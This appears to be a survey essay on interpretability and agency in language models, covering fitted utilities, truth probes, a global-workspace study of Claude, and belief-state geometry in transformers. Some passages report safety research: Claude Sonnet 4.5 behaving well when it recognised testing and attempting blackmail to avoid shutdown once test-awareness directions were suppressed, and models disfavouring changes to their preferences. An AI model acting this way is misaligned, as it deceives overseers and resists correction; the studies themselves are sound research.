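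The test is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because it assumes that every item's utility varies by the same amount, whereas they let the spread differ between outcomes. Their formula produces the rates of 63%, 99% and 75% in the example above, which violate the stricter condition. Cycles like the one with the athlete are a more serious problem, because the formula predicts that an outcome will be preferred more than half the time only if its average utility is higher, and averages can't form a cycle.

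Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. They see the rankings as different systems of values, absorbed from many authors. But OLMo 3 7B also needed about 4.9 to compare the populations of American cities, which isn't a question of values, so some of the extra rankings may reflect muddled knowledge instead.

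*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes another way to test coherence. It takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and expands each into seven versions, in which the property that makes the outcome worth choosing gets steadily stronger. If a model's preferences really depend on that property, the model should rank the versions in that order.

The most important criticism applies even if the rankings are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and used them to correctly predict 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked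 outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. The models also responded to the promised outcome in some cases, as their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. A motive could therefore have affected the quality of their work, but the fitted preferences did not act as one. Those preferences might still affect other behaviour, such as which tasks a model would pick. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests choices between actual tasks for this reason, and cites another recent study of actual choices that found only moderate coherence.

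Expected utility is among the best-developed theories of agency, yet having it did not stop researchers from treating a good fit as a sign of goals. A defender of theory could reply that a good theory would have prevented this by distinguishing ranking outcomes from working towards them. It might have, but Zhou and Ackerman got that distinction from the ordinary idea of a motive, and they needed an experiment to find out whether it mattered.

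It also affects how much weight to put on a result that seems to contradict Altair, who said that current models don't show instrumental convergence, of which wanting to keep one's goals is a standard example. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more its answers disfavored reversals of its strongest preferences. But disfavoring a change on a questionnaire is different from acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist such changes.

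## Applying concepts of belief and cognition to language models

The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted what models would choose but had no effect on how well the models performed. Similarly, researchers can find an internal state that matches the truth of sentences almost perfectly and still not know whether the model believes any of them.

### A probe that separates true from false

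Suppose researchers train a probe on a language model's activations to tell true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and it classifies 97% of new sentences correctly. This accuracy alone would not justify the inference that the model believes the sentences the probe marks as true. Azaria and Mitchell made a similar inference from a real probe in their 2023 paper, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

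But the probe might be tracking something other than truth. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that properties such as "common-folk knowledge" could produce nearly the same labels. If 970 of 1,000 test sentences are either truths that most people accept or falsehoods that most people reject, a state that tracks only popular opinion will also score 97%. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to test sentences where truth and popular opinion differ, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon".

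Another problem is that probes trained on affirmative sentences can fail on negated ones, as the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed with Azaria and Mitchell's probe. Bürger and colleagues later found two directions in the activations that carry information about truth. One, g, separates true from false sentences in the same way whether or not they are negated, while the other, p, reverses under negation. In simplified form, the activations contain g + p for a true affirmative sentence and g − p for a true negated one. For false sentences the signs are reversed, giving −g − p and −g + p.

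Suppose g and p are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction g + p. It gives a true affirmative sentence a score of (g + p)·(g + p) = 1 + 4 = 5 and a true negated one a score of (g + p)·(g − p) = 1 − 4 = −3. It therefore marks both "Russia is smaller than Hungary" and "Russia is not smaller than Hungary" as false. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate g.

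As with any probe, even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the information. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- *Accuracy:* the state should be correct in cases where one would expect the system to have true beliefs. The 97% is some evidence of this, but only if the test includes common misconceptions.
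- *Coherence:* the states should fit together. The probe that rejects both a sentence and its negation fails here.
- *Uniformity:* the same kind of state should occur across subjects. A probe trained on geography should also work on chemistry.
- *Use:* the state should guide what the system does. If researchers push the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" towards "false", the model should also change its answer about which of the two needs more postal workers.

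The imaginary probe has partly met one condition, and nobody has tested the others. Real probes have done better since Levinstein and Herrmann criticized them. Marks and Tegmark (2024) built new datasets to deal with the failures and found a truth direction that carried over between datasets in large enough models. They also showed that changing this direction altered whether a model treated a statement as true. Friedman and Duede report that other philosophers still find the evidence unclear on whether models use such directions.

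Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state is more or less belief-like depending on how well it meets each condition. Whether to call the state a "belief" therefore matters less, as with the competing definitions of agency. Someone building a lie detector mostly needs to know how well a state meets the conditions of use and uniformity, because a state that the model ignores, or that works only for geography, won't reveal lies about chemistry.

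### Why behaviour and surroundings matter

A state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A shooting instructor treats every gun as loaded, even one she has just unloaded. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1992 that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to show which of these a language model has, since accepted claims, like beliefs, can guide output, be consistent with one another, and occur across subjects.

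To tell belief from acceptance, a researcher has to change the model's situation. She could give it the same evidence about a gun in two prompts, one about shooting lessons and one about museum labels. If the model treats the gun as loaded only in the first, it probably accepts that the gun is loaded without believing it. She could also keep the prompt about shooting lessons and change the evidence. A list of true and false sentences varies neither the task nor the evidence.

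Testing for desires depends even more on varied situations. Friedman and Duede describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's defence of the view that language models have desires, which uses a list of eight typical features of desire. For example, a system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring that thing about, and to notice relevant information. A researcher can hardly check such tendencies in one set of activations, and has to offer the system different options and see what it does, as Zhou and Ackerman did when they made the quality of an essay matter.

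Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing desires. They want researchers to test behaviour across many environments and use internal tools as support. Their argument works well against a probe tested on a fixed list of sentences. It is less convincing as a reason to put behaviour first, because the gun experiment would be more informative with a probe. Behaviour alone can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests until researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising that it was being tested.

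### Logging what a system thinks

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets researchers the larger task of building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He calls this thought logging. An attitude in this sense consists of a proposition, such as "the house is on fire", and a relation to it, such as believing it or intending to bring it about. Part of an ideal log for a chatbot might read "believes that the user lives in Paris; wants to find out the user's budget".

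Most interpretability tools produce much less structured output. A tool might list active features for "Paris", "capital" and "France", but that doesn't show whether the model represents that Paris is the capital of France, represents this as an open question, or has just processed a quiz question about it.

The log also requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a picture shows a cat or a toy cat. If whatever activates a state determines its content, the state represents cat-shaped things. If its content depends on how the system uses it, and the system uses it to answer questions about what the animal eats, the state represents cats, and it misrepresents toy cats as real ones. The log entry would depend on which theory was used, and recording more activations wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

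This is a good case for the concept-first view, because the missing piece is conceptual. But philosophers have argued about theories of content for decades without agreeing on one. In the meantime, researchers could keep two logs, each based on a different theory, and look for cases where the difference affects a practical decision, though there might be very few such cases for real cats.

### Philosophers and neuroscientists as partners

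In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want philosophers involved throughout the research, with philosophy as an "ongoing partner" rather than a stage that must finish before experiments begin. They use three problems to support this view.

One question is how to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is a single correct division. Under that assumption, it looks like a failure when sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on whether a researcher wants to control its output or detect deception. That would make some of the disagreement between autoencoders harmless, but it wouldn't excuse disagreement that comes only from the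 random seed, which is unrelated to the researcher's purpose.

Another problem is that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content*. This distinction makes clear that whether a model represents its user's age is a different question from whether it uses single neurons or directions to do so, and that progress on one may not help with the other.

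The remaining problem is how to detect deception. On the standard philosophical account, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something that one doesn't believe. A model that plays a villain in a story does neither. So a lie detector that works from a model's internals has to find beliefs or something similar, and the four conditions apply here too. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that hide information. One conceals from inspectors that the model can write malware, one withholds home addresses, and one replaces a diagnosis for chest pain with advice to get emergency care. They argue that developers need ethics to decide which to remove. The definition of deception already helps with that decision, since a model that refuses to give an address hasn't caused anyone to believe anything false.

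The best evidence for a partnership between philosophers and interpretability researchers is a series of studies on whether language models can introspect. Early studies only measured how often models described themselves correctly. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model has a lot of information about systems like itself, so it could infer a correct description without introspecting. He then helped interpretability researchers design a stricter test, in which a model has to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Later experiments at Anthropic planted ideas in a model's activations and tested whether it noticed them. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, argued in 2026 that the results show a model can detect that something has changed, but not that it has direct access to what was planted.

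At every stage, somebody used a distinction to design or reinterpret an experiment without waiting for a complete theory of introspection. The weakness of this evidence is that Williams and colleagues chose the examples. Interpretability researchers might well have discovered the failure on negated sentences without help from philosophy, since adding "not" to a test set is an obvious test. Someone who hasn't read any philosophy seems less likely to think of the distinction between belief and acceptance.

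Vilas and colleagues (2024) turn to cognitive neuroscience instead. They argue that critics of interpretability raise problems neuroscientists have already had to deal with, and that interpretability researchers should adapt neuroscientists' strategies for building explanations. Neuroscience can also offer a stock of experiments, which philosophy mostly can't. But these experiments may work no better than they did in neuroscience, and Jonas and Kording showed how badly some standard ones do on a microprocessor. A study from July 2026 lets us see what such borrowing can achieve.

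### A global workspace in language models

The borrowed theory starts from the fact that people are unaware of most of what their brains do. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as vision and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information enters a *global workspace* that all the processors can access. A person can then talk about this information, keep it in mind, and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop a version of the theory in which neurons with long fibres share the information. They summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its study.

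Philosophers call this kind of availability *access consciousness* and distinguish it from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience feels like. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked only for access consciousness and took no position on whether models feel anything.

They started with one sign of being in the workspace, that people can report what is there. They looked for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to produce a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word), either immediately or later in the text. If h is the activation at some layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer at the same or a later position in the text, they calculated

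J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over a thousand texts. This tells them how much a small change in h typically changes what comes out at the end. Combining J with the step that normally turns final activations into scores for tokens gives one direction for every token. Because of the averaging, a direction has to promote its word across many contexts and not only in one text. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can make up (usually at most 25) the *J-space*. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

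To test whether the J-space matters, researchers exchanged one concept for another. If an activation is (3, 0.5, 7), where the first number measures "soccer" and the second measures "rugby", the exchange swaps only those two numbers, producing (0.5, 3, 7). After the exchange, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named rugby instead of soccer as the sport it was thinking of. This result confirms only that the lens works as designed.

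The other results were less predictable. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

The lens might have found only one of many ways to change the model's answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate ideas without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Exchanging the inside part, which had only about 10–15% of the variation, produced the matching answer 61% of the time. Exchanging the outside part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% if the researchers also held the relevant J-space readings fixed. This comparison is among the strongest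 evidence in the study because it shows that the small part inside the J-space has most of the effect on the answer.

The workspace theory also implies that routine processing can go on without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
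| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

In a second experiment, the model had to track the length of each line of a text to break lines in the right places. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

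Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, had a similarly uneven effect. The model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but got almost none of the two-step questions right.

The evidence that many processes can read the same J-space content is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in sixteen kinds of question. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the number directions may poorly match how the model represents numbers.

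### Responses to the study

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". It is a success for their own theory, but they also list important differences between transformers and the brain. A transformer has no workspace neurons, no recurrent loops to keep a thought active, no body, and no lasting memory of past conversations. They also thought at first that the study had not shown *ignition*, in which information enters the human workspace suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, or not at all.

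Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by feeding the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network they were close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

Another test came from psychologists' research on conscious control. The model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to either name the country or name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. A test designed for people thus revealed an effect that nobody seems to have looked for in a language model before.

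Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, of the AI consciousness group Eleos, distinguish three claims that are conflated in the phrase "global workspace". A model might have a set of representations that it can report and reason with. These representations might also form a single stream, with common mechanisms controlling what enters the stream and what the stream affects. Finally, the stream might connect separate specialised modules, as in the original theory. They find strong evidence for the set, suggestive evidence for the stream, and little for the modules. They also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on output, so the unusually wide influence of these directions could partly reflect how Gurnee and colleagues chose them.

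Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, declined to judge whether the J-space resembles a global workspace and called that claim the least interesting. He had already expected something like the J-space because a model that answers in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits use a result, it is efficient to store it in a consistent form.

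Nanda and two colleagues also repeated parts of the study on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They found a weak effect on what the model reported and clearer effects for translation, but their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed. On the two-step questions, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate idea. This raises the possibility that "France" and "Paris" share a direction, so that exchanging the country changes the answer directly, without any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this in Claude, where exchanging the intermediate idea took effect about 17% earlier in the network. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks the failures may come from mistakes or from a weaker model. A more cautious reading is that the replication confirms that the lens finds something real in Qwen, but not that Qwen reasons with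 it as Claude does.

### What remains without the name

If Gurnee and colleagues had called the J-space "shared storage for intermediate results" and never mentioned consciousness, their experiments with the spider and the Spanish passages would be just as good. So would their comparison between the parts inside and outside the J-space. All of these show what happens to the output after a particular change. The effect on two-step questions and the sharp switch between countries would also stand.

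One practical result would stand without the concept of a workspace, and so would an objection to it. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs of a safety test in which it could have used knowledge of an affair to avoid being shut down. After the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the rate at which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda warns that the change may come partly from stopping the model from writing those words, which would affect its later reasoning.

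Without the resemblance to a human mechanism, the conclusions about consciousness would lose their basis. The Eleos researchers think it is modestly more likely than they did before that language models have experiences, and they base this on that resemblance. A post about the J-space on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, concludes that the study shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space content made the model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. But the removal also flattened its descriptions of an imaginary person opening a letter, so the result may reflect how the model writes more than what it experiences.

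Still, some of the experiments might never have happened without the theory. The mixed-country and croissant tests both came from research on human consciousness, and researchers starting from general ideas about storage would have been less likely to think of them. The borrowed concept, which came from decades of work on people, was most useful as a source of tests. Gurnee and colleagues could use it without first settling the ongoing dispute over whether it is the right theory of the brain.

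The study also does little to establish that the model has beliefs. The exchanges are good evidence that the model uses "spider", but that concept on its own is neither true nor false, so the condition of accuracy doesn't yet apply to it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the J-space as an unordered collection of concepts. The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not whether the model has combined them into the thought that spiders have eight legs, which is what Chalmers would want to log.

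## Theories that predicted internal structure before it was observed

The global workspace theory suggested useful experiments on language models, but it describes brains, so it gave no exact figures for what a network should contain. A theory that gives exact figures tests the concept-first view more fairly, because researchers can write down the prediction before they examine the network. Natural latents have not yet produced such a prediction for a real network, and Altair sees nothing to check by experiment until he has a theory. Other theorists have got further, but to judge their results we need to know what the theory fixed in advance, what researchers measured, and what they then adjusted to fit the data.

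### Tracking a hidden process

Suppose a machine is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and makes one sound per step. It beeps 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B, and otherwise clicks. After each sound, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Mathematicians call this kind of process a *hidden Markov model*.

A listener who has no idea of the state gives A a probability of 0.5. If the machine beeps, the probability that it was in A rises to

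0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The machine may then switch, so before the next sound the probability of A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The pair (0.74, 0.26) is the listener's *belief state*. "Belief" here means only a list of probabilities, so the term leaves open whether a network believes anything in the philosophical sense.

One formula covers both steps. If η is the old belief state and x is the sound, the new belief state is

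η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i, column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chance that a machine in state i makes sound x and moves to state j. For a beep, the rows are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the multiplication gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26).

To predict as well as possible, the listener needs the belief state or something equivalent to it. Counting beeps isn't enough, because the order of the sounds matters. A beep followed by a click leaves the probability of A at 0.43, but a click followed by a beep leaves it at 0.57, since the later sound is better evidence about the present.

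This reasoning comes from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the same idea through several fields that reached it independently, including 1965 work on decisions under uncertainty. The idea is therefore much older than the networks researchers now apply it to.

### A fractal in the activations

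In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues reasoned that a transformer trained to predict the output of a process with hidden states should represent the belief states in its activations. They tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1. We can therefore draw it as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

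For each token, the formula moves every point of the triangle to a new position. The points that an ideal predictor can reach therefore form three smaller, distorted copies of the whole pattern, one for each token. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the pattern a fractal. Its exact shape can be derived from the process without reference to any network.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input. They used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional slice of these activations that matched the predicted beliefs. The fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle,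 so the method would not have produced the fractal from just any activations.

The researchers still had to choose which layers to examine and fit a formula of the form b = Wa + c, where a is the list of activations and b is the belief state. For Mess3, W and c contain 195 numbers. The theory does not imply that a linear formula will work, so Shai and colleagues treat linearity as an empirical finding. Somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves another of the tasks perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The proof that a predictor must keep all this information applies to recurrent networks, which pass a state from one token to the next, and only suggests a hypothesis about transformers.

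The fractal is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the example with beeps, if b is the probability of A, the chance that the next sound is a beep is 0.2 + 0.6b, so if that chance is 0.644, b must be 0.74. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3 has the same property. A network that stored only the next-token probabilities, in linear form, would therefore produce the same fractal.

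A second process in the 2024 experiments avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between these belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. The second process therefore gives better evidence that the network represents more than its prediction for the next bit.

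However, Shai and colleagues could not read these beliefs well from any single layer, including the final one, and had to combine the activations from all of them. They explain that a distinction that makes no difference to the next token can disappear before the output. This explanation is reasonable, but the theory did not specify how the beliefs would spread across the layers.

### A second fractal and a revised theory

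In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked halfway through a one-layer transformer, just after its attention heads had acted, and found another fractal with a different shape. The original theory could not explain this fractal because it describes an ideal predictor and does not account for how a transformer works.

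Exact updating goes through the tokens in order, and each new belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore modified the theory so that each token makes its own separate correction:

P(state) + sum over tokens of [P(state | that token) − P(state)]

In the example with beeps, the two methods give these values for the probability of A before the next sound:

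| Sounds so far | Exact updating | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| One beep | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two beeps | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Three beeps | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The second method exaggerates because it treats each beep as entirely new information, although a second beep is less surprising after the first. Its last value isn't a valid probability. In the transformer, the step after attention has to correct such errors, and the final activations matched the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive how that step corrects them.

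According to the revised theory, the attention paid to a token should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further back, where x is the chance that Mess3 moves to a particular other state. For x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55. The researchers had already seen attention fall off at about this rate and used that observation to guide the derivation, so the result was not purely a prediction. From the guessed attention pattern, they derived how the information each token contributes should relate to the attention it receives. This relationship held in the trained network, except for a discrepancy in the first two positions.

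Values of x above one third provided a more demanding test, because 1 − 3x is then negative and the corrections should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern, but two heads with opposite effects can. Networks with one head did worse on these processes, and networks with two heads learned the predicted arrangement. Agreement with the theory was best when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and gradually worsened outside that range.

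Benson-Tilsen could rightly point out that the researchers knew what to calculate only because they had the concept of a belief state. Vaintrob would also be right to point out that they then found something unexpected, repaired the theory, and made better predictions with the repaired version, much as he says physicists do.

### Five hidden processes at once

Natural text probably depends on many hidden factors at once, such as the topic, the writer's mood and the grammar of the sentence. A network that kept a probability for every combination of these would quickly run out of dimensions in its activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a network would need with and without keeping all these probabilities.

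The training data came from five small processes run side by side, with their outputs combined into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional state. A joint representation covers all 3⁵ = 243 combinations and varies in 242 dimensions. A *factored* representation tracks each process separately in two dimensions, for a total of 10, and loses no information if the processes are independent.

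The researchers measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint representation would need 135 dimensions and the factored one 10. The trained transformer used 11. Its activations for different processes also lay almost at right angles, as the factored representation requires. This count involves no probe, so the researchers had much less freedom to fit the answer than in the 2024 experiments.

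But the mathematics allowed both possibilities, and an experiment decided between them. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the factored version lose information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, which the ideal of perfect prediction would not suggest. The activations spread into more dimensions only later, as training continued to penalise the networks' errors.

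### Language models and ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues tested six openly available language models not trained on hidden Markov models. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by such a process, in a prompt like "F Q V F Q". The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the belief states, with peak scores between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes (1 is perfect).

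These scores are high partly because the probes were easy to fit. For one of the models, the probe used 4,096 activations but was fitted on only 1,000 positions. The researchers guarded against this by scoring it on 4,000 other positions. They also tested sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before it. Probes often did surprisingly well on these too, but they usually did better on the genuine sequences, and the size of the advantage tended to vary as the theory implied. For two of the four families of process, the probes also recovered more about the beliefs than next-letter probabilities could explain.

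Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations to match a different belief state. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting random beliefs did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the model uses something in that part of its activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the whole belief state, because changing a belief usually also changes the probabilities for the next letter. The researchers chose the 40 processes partly because models predict them well, so the result may not hold for every process.

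The theory is harder to test on ordinary text because nobody can write down the hidden process that produces English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding a hidden process of his own. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged on an imaginary ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a small transformer on the text and probed it for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight directions.

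The probe scored 0.49. A comparison network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring, since both networks can often infer the active direction from the words themselves. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to having learned how the hidden state moves. The difference vanished on text before the first change, where having learned this can't help, which supports the explanation.

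The average activations for the eight directions gave clearer evidence. Some of their variation traced a circle, and the true order of the directions fitted that circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible circular orders. In the comparison networks, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

Neither experiment discovers a hidden variable already present in ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such variables in a pretrained language model and calls it an open question whether belief states exist for things like the style of a passage or the grammatical role of a word. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

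Once researchers know the hidden process, they can use the theory to work out what form to look for, but it doesn't identify the hidden states of English. Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction to supply those categories. Someone who had them could calculate the belief states and look for them, but for now researchers have to propose categories and see which ones work.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

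*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a system can do instead of what it predicts. It proves that an agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent must have at least two actions and see the full state. For any goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

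The proof gives the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. It is told to push about 100 times and finish with either at most r openings or more than r, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot will choose "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. An investigator who tries different values of r will find that the choice switches near 70, and so learn the probability without pushing the door.

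The error in an estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate gets more accurate as the agent succeeds more often and handles longer goals. For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. Making the goals about four times as long halves this bound. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the error could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action don't need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can recover anything from them.

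They also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell at roughly the rate the theorem suggests as the agents mastered longer goals.

The method uses only the agent's choices, so nobody had to fit a probe, but for the same reason the theorem doesn't show where in a network the model is. Suppose an agent is an enormous table with one row for every combination of history and goal, and an action in each row. If the actions are good enough, the theorem applies. An investigator could work out from them that the door opens 70% of the time, but no row would contain that number, and the agent would never use it to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove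 the model exists, not that the agent uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues had to examine the Sokoban network itself to find weights that extend a path, which showed them where part of such a model was and what it did.

The investigator must also supply the list of states, so if the robot divides the world into states that people have no words for, the method won't reveal them. Even so, the theorem improves on one from 1970 that people often quote as proof that a good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in the 1970 theorem could be a rule that gives the same action in every state. Their own theorem at least guarantees accurate information about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) deals with agents that can't see everything, a case their proof left out.

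The theorem also came rather late as a prediction of internal structure, because Li and colleagues had already found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT. Richens and colleagues cite that work as part of their motivation. They added an argument that similar structure must exist in a much wider class of systems, including ones nobody has built.

### A mechanics of training

Neither belief states nor the world-model theorem explains how training produces internal structure. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*, is starting to emerge. They want it to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions about the training process, the resulting weights and activations, and the network's performance.

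Their evidence includes simplified networks that people can solve exactly. A *deep linear network* has several layers but never replaces negative numbers with zero. Take the smallest one, which multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and suppose the right answer is s times the input. If a and b start out equal, and training follows the gradient in very small steps, their product u = ab changes at the rate

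du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Progress is slow at first, because u is small, then fast, and then slow again as u approaches s. If u starts at 0.01, it gets halfway to s = 1 at time 2.3, but halfway to s = 0.25 only at time 6.4. A network learning several such patterns will therefore learn the strong ones first, each in its own burst. This difference in timing comes entirely from the extra layer, because with a single weight that starts at zero, u would get halfway to either value of s at the same time, 0.7.

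The equation predicts the shape and timing of the learning curve, but applying it still requires measuring the strengths and the starting point. It is harder to determine whether the result carries over to nonlinear networks, and Simon and colleagues expect the emerging theory to fail in some small or specially constructed cases.

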